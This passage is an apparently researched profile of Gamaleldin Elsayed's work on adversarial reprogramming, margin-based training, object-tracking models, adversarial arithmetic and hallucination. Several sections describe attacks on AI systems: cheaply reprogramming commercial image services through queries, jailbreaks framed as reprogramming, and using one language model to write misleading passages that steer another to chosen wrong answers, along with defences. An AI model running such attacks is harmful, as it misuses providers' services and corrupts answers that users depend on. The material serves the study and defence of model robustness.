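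Other researchers soon saw that the method could adapt a network to a new task without access to its weights. Fine-tuning, the usual approach, requires that access because it adjusts the weights. In *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020) adapted image classifiers using only queries. They changed the pattern in random directions, measured how much each change affected the loss, and combined the results to estimate the gradient.

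They applied this to three medical problems with few training examples: recognizing melanoma, eye damage from diabetes, and autism (from brain-scan data). Reprogramming beat fine-tuning on these problems, probably because a pattern has far fewer adjustable numbers than a network and so needs less data. They also reprogrammed two commercial image services for the autism task for less than $24 in total, so an attacker would have had to spend very little. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) reported that nobody had yet proposed a defence against the query-only version, and tested one borrowed from work on ordinary adversarial examples.

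More recent services seem harder to reprogram in this way. In *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to improve how OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o classifies satellite images. The model classified 59.4% of the images correctly without a pattern, 59.1% with the method of Tsai and colleagues, which cost $72, and 60.1% with a later query-only method, which cost $101. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model is robust enough to ignore the patterns.

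Their alternative sends each training image to the service once, trains a single layer on top of a freely available network to imitate the service's answers, and then reprograms that local network with full access to its weights. It reached 87.2% for 30 cents. The GPT-4o comparison covers only one set of images, and on photographs of food, even reprogramming with full access made another model worse. Still, if these figures are typical, it makes little economic sense to steal computation from a modern service through learned pixel patterns.

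### The link to prompting

People routinely change a language model's task by changing its input when they write a prompt. Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May (2021) made the connection between prompting and adversarial reprogramming explicit in *WARP*. They placed a few artificial "words" around a text and learned them the way Elsayed's team had learned the frame. Each "word" was a list of numbers like those a language model uses internally to represent words, but it didn't have to match any real word.

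The method scored 81.6 on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, with fewer than 25,000 trained parameters per task. Fine-tuning all 355 million parameters of the same model gave 88.1. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found it puzzling that a frame can make a photograph classifier read digits, but thought the approach more natural for language, where many tasks can be written as text to complete and both the program and the data are words.

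Ye and colleagues go further and treat reprogrammed classifiers, learned prompts of this kind and ordinary written prompts as instances of one principle, in which the model stays fixed and the user changes the input and how to interpret the output. This classification is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that prompting grew out of Elsayed's work. They trace only the reprogramming of classifiers to the 2018 paper, and trace learned and written prompts to separate research on language models. Hambardzumyan and colleagues credit Elsayed's work directly, but they also describe a similar method that Li and Liang developed in parallel and did not present as adversarial reprogramming.

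The 2018 warning about forbidden uses also applies to jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce content its safeguards should block. Ye and colleagues count these as a kind of reprogramming. They add that it is unclear whether the model's developer, the prompt's writer or whoever deployed the system would be liable for the result.

### Training networks to keep their distance

During his residency, Elsayed also worked on defence. He, Krishnan and colleagues proposed a training method that makes networks harder to mislead with small perturbations in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, a NeurIPS paper first posted in March 2018. The method offers no guarantee against reprogramming, whose patterns can be large.

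Think of each image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel value. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where the network gives both the same score, and the margin is the distance from this boundary to the nearest training example. If the network classifies every training example correctly with a margin of γ, no perturbation smaller than γ can change its answer on any of them. For a linear classifier the margin has an exact formula, which is the basis of an older method called the support vector machine. In a deep network the boundary is too complicated for that, so the team treated the scores as if they were linear near each example:

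distance ≈ |f_i(x) − f_j(x)| / ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖_q

Here f_i and f_j are the scores of the two classes, and the gradients give the rate at which each score changes with the input. The formula divides one class's lead by the fastest rate at which a perturbation can shrink it. The value of q depends on how one measures the size of a perturbation. If size means the largest change to any pixel value, q is 1 and the denominator is a sum of absolute values.

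Training then penalizes each example for falling short of a chosen margin. Suppose the right class leads by 3 and a perturbation of size 1 can reduce the lead by 1.5. The example is then 2 from the decision boundary, so with a target margin of 3 the penalty is 1. If the wrong class leads by 3 instead, the example is 2 from the boundary on the wrong side and needs to be 3 past it on the right side, so the penalty is 5.

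Earlier margin methods for deep networks mostly worked on the final scores. Elsayed and colleagues could apply theirs at any layer by replacing the input x in the formula with the layer's output and taking gradients with respect to that output. A margin at a hidden layer means a small disturbance to the network's internal representation of an image won't change the answer. Margins at several layers worked better than a margin at the input alone. The extra calculations made training about 20% to 60% slower, even with shortcuts such as considering only the strongest rival class on ImageNet.

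With plenty of clean data the method brought no gain over cross-entropy, the standard training loss. Both reached 99.4% on MNIST and 78% on ImageNet. The differences appeared under worse conditions:

- **Wrong labels.** When the team gave 80% of the MNIST training digits a random wrong label, the best margin network still classified 96.4% of test digits correctly, against 93.9% for the standard one. On CIFAR-10 the gain was 4 to 10 percentage points across noise levels.
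- **Little data.** With only 68 training digits, a margin network did about 3.7 points better. On CIFAR-10 with 1% or 5% of the data, the gain was 2.5 points.
- **Adversarial perturbations.** At one fairly high strength (ε = 0.1), accuracy on MNIST images designed to fool another network rose from 67% to 90%. The gain on CIFAR-10 was about 14 points. On ImageNet, against a one-step attack that used the network's own weights, accuracy rose from 33% to 44%.

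An ImageNet network that misclassifies 56% of attacked images is still easy to fool. The team tested only two closely related attacks, and because the distance is an approximation, a large calculated margin does not prove that a network is safe from other attacks. On MNIST, the margin method's advantage over standard training also shrank when both networks went through adversarial training. But the margin method helped when labels were wrong or data was scarce, while adversarial training did not.

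## Work on video and language models, and his present role

Google Research describes Elsayed's aim as designing better machine-learning models with inspiration from neuroscience. Until 2023 he worked mostly on vision, and in the early years he often collaborated with Simon Kornblith, also at Google. With Kornblith and Quoc Le, he built Saccader (2019), an image classifier that uses only a few selected places in a photograph, so users can see which parts it relied on. With Kornblith, Prajit Ramachandran and Jonathon Shlens, he designed network layers (2020) that relax, by an adjustable amount, the convolutional rule of applying the same filters everywhere in an image. His dblp bibliography also includes a 2023 paper, with 42 authors, on a vision model with 22 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the largest earlier model of its type.

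### Separating objects by predicting depth

A video reaches a network as grids of pixel values that don't mark where one object ends and the next begins. Engineers usually supply that information by having people outline objects by hand. In *SAVi++*, Elsayed, Mahendran and colleagues (2022) tried to do without the outlines. Elsayed initiated and led the project with Thomas Kipf, a Google colleague and his coauthor on several papers about how networks can learn about objects.

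The model keeps a fixed number of "slots", each a list of numbers that can describe one object. An encoder turns each video frame into a map of visual features, and the slots compete for parts of that map. A decoder then turns each slot separately into two pictures. One is an estimate of how far away things are, and the other is a mask that determines how much this estimate counts at each pixel. The model's prediction for a pixel combines the slots:

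depth = m₁d₁ + m₂d₂ + … + m_K d_K

Here d_k is slot k's estimate for the pixel and m_k is its mask value. The mask values at each pixel add up to 1. Another module predicts how the slots will change by the next frame, which helps each slot track the same object as it moves.

Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and measured depth. Depth changes gradually across the side of a car and jumps at the car's outline. A slot can describe one such surface more easily than several at different distances, so the masks end up following objects even though the model is given no outlines. The team trained on log(1 + d) instead of the distance d to give nearby objects more weight. With d in metres, the difference between 5 and 10 metres becomes 0.61, while that between 50 and 55 becomes only 0.09.

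SAVi, an earlier model by Kipf, Elsayed and others, predicted motion between frames instead of depth. Motion doesn't distinguish a parked car from the road behind it, and when the camera moves, everything in the picture moves. SAVi++ can learn from both motion and depth. It also has a larger encoder, and the team trained it on randomly cropped video to make it less dependent on details of the training set.

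They compared the two models on computer-generated videos of everyday objects. The table gives the area shared by the predicted and true regions as a percentage of the area they cover together. Every method received a box around each object in the first frame.

| Method | All objects moving | Most objects still | Most objects still, camera moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the first-frame boxes in place | 12.3 | 42.8 | 32.9 |
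| Contrastive random walk | 27.8 | 45.3 | 47.5 |
| SAVi | 43.1 | 22.7 | 30.7 |
| SAVi++ | 45.2 | 48.3 | 47.1 |

On videos where most objects stood still, SAVi did worse than a baseline of boxes that never moved. SAVi++ did far better, although on the hardest videos it only matched the contrastive random walk, which carries labels from frame to frame by visual similarity but doesn't build a description of each object. The team also removed the new components one at a time, and on videos with a moving camera, performance fell most without the depth signal.

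The real-world test used 1,000 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long, from the driverless-car company Waymo. Waymo's cars measure distance with laser pulses (LiDAR), which give a depth for only scattered pixels, so the team left the other pixels out of the training loss. Because the scenes had no object outlines, the team scored the model against boxes around the objects. Over ten frames, or two seconds, SAVi++ reached an overlap of 49.7%, compared with 44.3% for leaving the first-frame boxes in place and 67.6% for a supervised model.

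SAVi++'s gain over motionless boxes is modest, but SAVi failed on these videos, scoring 10.3% even when trained on the same depth data. SAVi++ also didn't need precise depth measurements, and still tracked objects after the team added random errors with a standard deviation of 40 centimetres.

SAVi++ had some help in learning about objects, since it relied on the boxes in the first frame. Elsayed and colleagues had promising early results without the boxes, but the tracking was less consistent. The model also had no specific mechanism for recognizing an object that left the picture and came back. In 2023 Kipf, Elsayed and others improved the slots in *Invariant Slot Attention*, which describes positions relative to each object's location, size and orientation. A network then doesn't have to relearn what an object looks like in every part of the picture, and can learn from less data.

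Michael Mozer, who advised on SAVi++ and worked on the 2023 human-vision experiments, was Elsayed's other main collaborator in this period. They and several colleagues studied what happens when a network switches between tasks before mastering either. Like people, the networks forgot a task but relearned it faster, and they did worse just after a switch. In a related paper, the group split each weight into parts that learn and fade at different speeds, so a network could adapt quickly without losing older knowledge.

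### Simple sums as a test of robustness

By late 2023 Elsayed was working on language models with a large Google DeepMind team that included Kornblith and Sohl-Dickstein. In *Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) asked models to add two small numbers after reading a misleading passage. Elsayed helped conceive the study and write the paper, while others ran the experiments.

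Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, often has to start by defining good behaviour, which people disagree about. Arithmetic avoids this problem because a sum has one right answer, which a program can usually check. Large language models add one-digit numbers so easily that a wrong answer suggests the misleading passage caused the error, rather than a lack of skill. Because the questions are in ordinary language, an attacker can still phrase a misleading argument in countless ways.

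The team used one language model to attack another. The attacking model wrote arguments for a wrong answer, and the researchers inserted each one into the question. They kept the arguments that made the target model give that answer. This method requires only the target's outputs, whereas the attacks in Elsayed's 2018 papers started from networks whose weights the team knew. The arguments are readable English, unlike most image perturbations, which look like noise.

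They tested Google's PaLM 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude and Claude 2, and all of them could be misled. The Claude models were the most resistant, and GPT-4 wrote the most effective passages. Within the PaLM 2 family, larger models were not clearly more robust. Steering a model to a particular wrong answer was almost as easy as causing any mistake, and answers further from the truth were typically easier to induce.

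The team's first defence was to train a PaLM 2 model further with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. They penalized wrong answers, and the model became much better at resisting new misleading passages of the same kind. Misleading passages didn't have to make up most of the training data, but their share had to be above a certain threshold. Training on 30,000 examples instead of 500 made no appreciable difference to accuracy on new ones.

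The researchers wrote other kinds of attack by hand to test whether the protection was general. These almost always worked on the original model. The trained model resisted all but one kind better, but small changes to the wording at the end of the question could make an attack succeed or fail. When they repeated a false statement before the sum, the attack worked immediately on the original model but only after thousands of repetitions on the trained model.

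Progress slowed after about 500 training steps, and after about 1,000 the model started to fail at copying short strings from two examples, which it had previously done well. It also got worse at some unrelated tasks, such as identifying films from emoji, but its performance on arithmetic problems embedded in stories did not change.

The second defence left the model unchanged and had a large PaLM 2 model revise its answers. The larger model followed six written rules, including ignoring confusing details and relying on its existing knowledge. With these revisions, a smaller PaLM 2 model without the special training did almost as well as one with it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rules and how much from using a powerful second model. Neither defence stopped every attack, and revision made the specially trained model perform worse, which Freeman and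 colleagues could not explain.

The models in this study are now several generations old, so their failure rates are no guide to those of current models. A related weakness persisted in a much stronger model, even without an attacker. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models, describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the 1990s video game Pokémon Blue. At several points the model spent many hours trying to find or deliver an item that exists only in a later remake. Such errors could take a very long time to undo once they entered the model's own goals and summaries. In a second run, telling the model to disregard its prior knowledge of the game appeared to prevent several such errors, though it may also have kept the model from using helpful knowledge.

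### Measuring hallucination exactly

Searching for an item that the game doesn't contain is an example of hallucination, in which a model produces something plausible but false. When a language model gets a fact wrong, researchers usually can't tell whether the fact was missing from its training data, the model failed to memorize it, or the model learned a falsehood from the data. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* by controlling all of their models' training data. Elsayed was one of four core contributors.

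A knowledge graph stores facts as triplets of subject, predicate and object, such as an album, "has track" and a song title. The team trained models from scratch on 1%, 10% or all of more than 550 million triplets from Google's own knowledge graph. The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters, which was small even then. To test a model, the researchers gave it a subject and a predicate and had it complete the triplet. They counted the answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects given for that pair in the training data. When the tested fact was in the training data, a hallucination therefore meant that the model had failed to reproduce a fact it was trained on.

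For a fixed set of facts, larger models that trained for longer hallucinated less. But the largest model got about 5% of the facts in the smallest data set wrong even after 100 or more passes through it. On facts they had not seen, every model hallucinated at least half the time, because nobody can work out most song titles or birth dates from other facts.

For a model of a given size, training on more data made the results worse, whereas in language modelling more text usually improves predictions. Each triplet was a separate fact to memorize and appeared only once in each pass through the data. Ordinary text repeats many facts in different words, which probably helps models retain them.

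Getting the error rate down to 5% took a model about ten times as large as the standard recommendation from a 2022 DeepMind study for that amount of data. It also took at least 20 passes through the data, instead of the usual one or a few. Training for that long tended to make the models worse on facts outside the training set.

The team could reduce the largest model's error rate from about 5% to 1.5% by lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers. But this also made the model leave out correct answers, so a low hallucination rate can simply reflect a model making fewer claims. For example, suppose a paper has four authors, and a model asked 16 times to name one gives the first author 12 times, the second 3 times and a wrong name once. It has hallucinated in 1 of 16 answers and found two of the four authors. At a temperature of zero, it would give the first author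 every time, so it would never hallucinate but would find only one author.

The researchers then trained detectors to recognize hallucinated answers. The best detectors were copies of the language model with all their weights retrained for the task. Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector because if only 5% of answers are hallucinations, a detector that never flags any is right 95% of the time. The team instead used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector catches more hallucinations with fewer false alarms. On this measure, larger language models' hallucinations were harder to detect.

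The measure depends on how common hallucinations are, although Hron and colleagues wrote that it does not. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hallucinations and 5% of correct answers. If a small model hallucinates in 500 of 1,000 answers, the detector flags 400 hallucinations and 25 correct answers, so 94% of its flags are correct. If a large model hallucinates in only 50 of 1,000, the detector flags 40 hallucinations and about 48 correct answers. Only 46% of its flags are then correct, even though it is equally good at telling hallucinations from correct answers in both cases.

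The larger models' hallucinations may therefore have scored as harder to detect partly because they were rarer, rather than subtler. The team acknowledged that this imbalance strongly affected the detectors and that they had not otherwise corrected for it. Either way, anyone checking a more accurate model's answers would face a larger share of false alarms.

The study suggested that letting a model look facts up might take fewer resources than making it memorize them. Google later tested these abilities separately. *Gemini 2.5* includes one benchmark for recalling facts without a search engine and another for answering from documents the user supplies.

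### Google DeepMind and the present role

Elsayed's affiliation changed from Google Research in the SAVi++ paper of June 2022 to Google DeepMind in the arithmetic paper of November 2023. The change probably reflects the merger of April 2023, not a move to a new employer. In September 2025, his Google Research page still listed him as a research scientist at Google Brain.

The latest dated evidence of his position is the August 2024 knowledge-graph paper, which also gives his affiliation as Google DeepMind. This is not conclusive, because the paper has a footnote, "Work done while at Google DeepMind", for authors who had left. No later source establishes where he works, so his role in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

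*Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Google's first Gemini models, also credits him, as a "contributor" who was partially involved rather than a "core contributor" who had a significant impact throughout. The names are in random order, and the report doesn't describe individual contributions. Staff from across Google worked on the project, so the credit is not separate evidence that he worked at Google DeepMind. Elsayed does not appear to be among the more than 3,000 people credited in the 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, but his absence would not mean that he had left Google. Seliem El-Sayed, who is listed there, is a different person.

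His publication record doesn't settle the question either. As of November 2025, *Gamaleldin F. Elsayed*, a list on the bibliography site csauthors, showed no publications after 2024. Patent Leaderboard's *Gamaleldin Elsayed* lists two patents granted to Google in 2025 that name him as an inventor, but they cover the adjustable network layers of 2020 and the original SAVi. Patents are often granted years after filing, so these are weak evidence of where he worked in 2025.

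A web search found no talks or interviews in which Elsayed speaks personally about AI safety, alignment or governance, though it could easily have missed a recorded talk or a social-media post. His known statements on these subjects are all co-authored. They include the warnings about misuse in the 2018 papers, the 2024 article with Mozer on altered images, and the arithmetic paper's argument that simple sums are a useful small-scale model of the alignment problem. None sets out a position on how governments or companies should govern AI.
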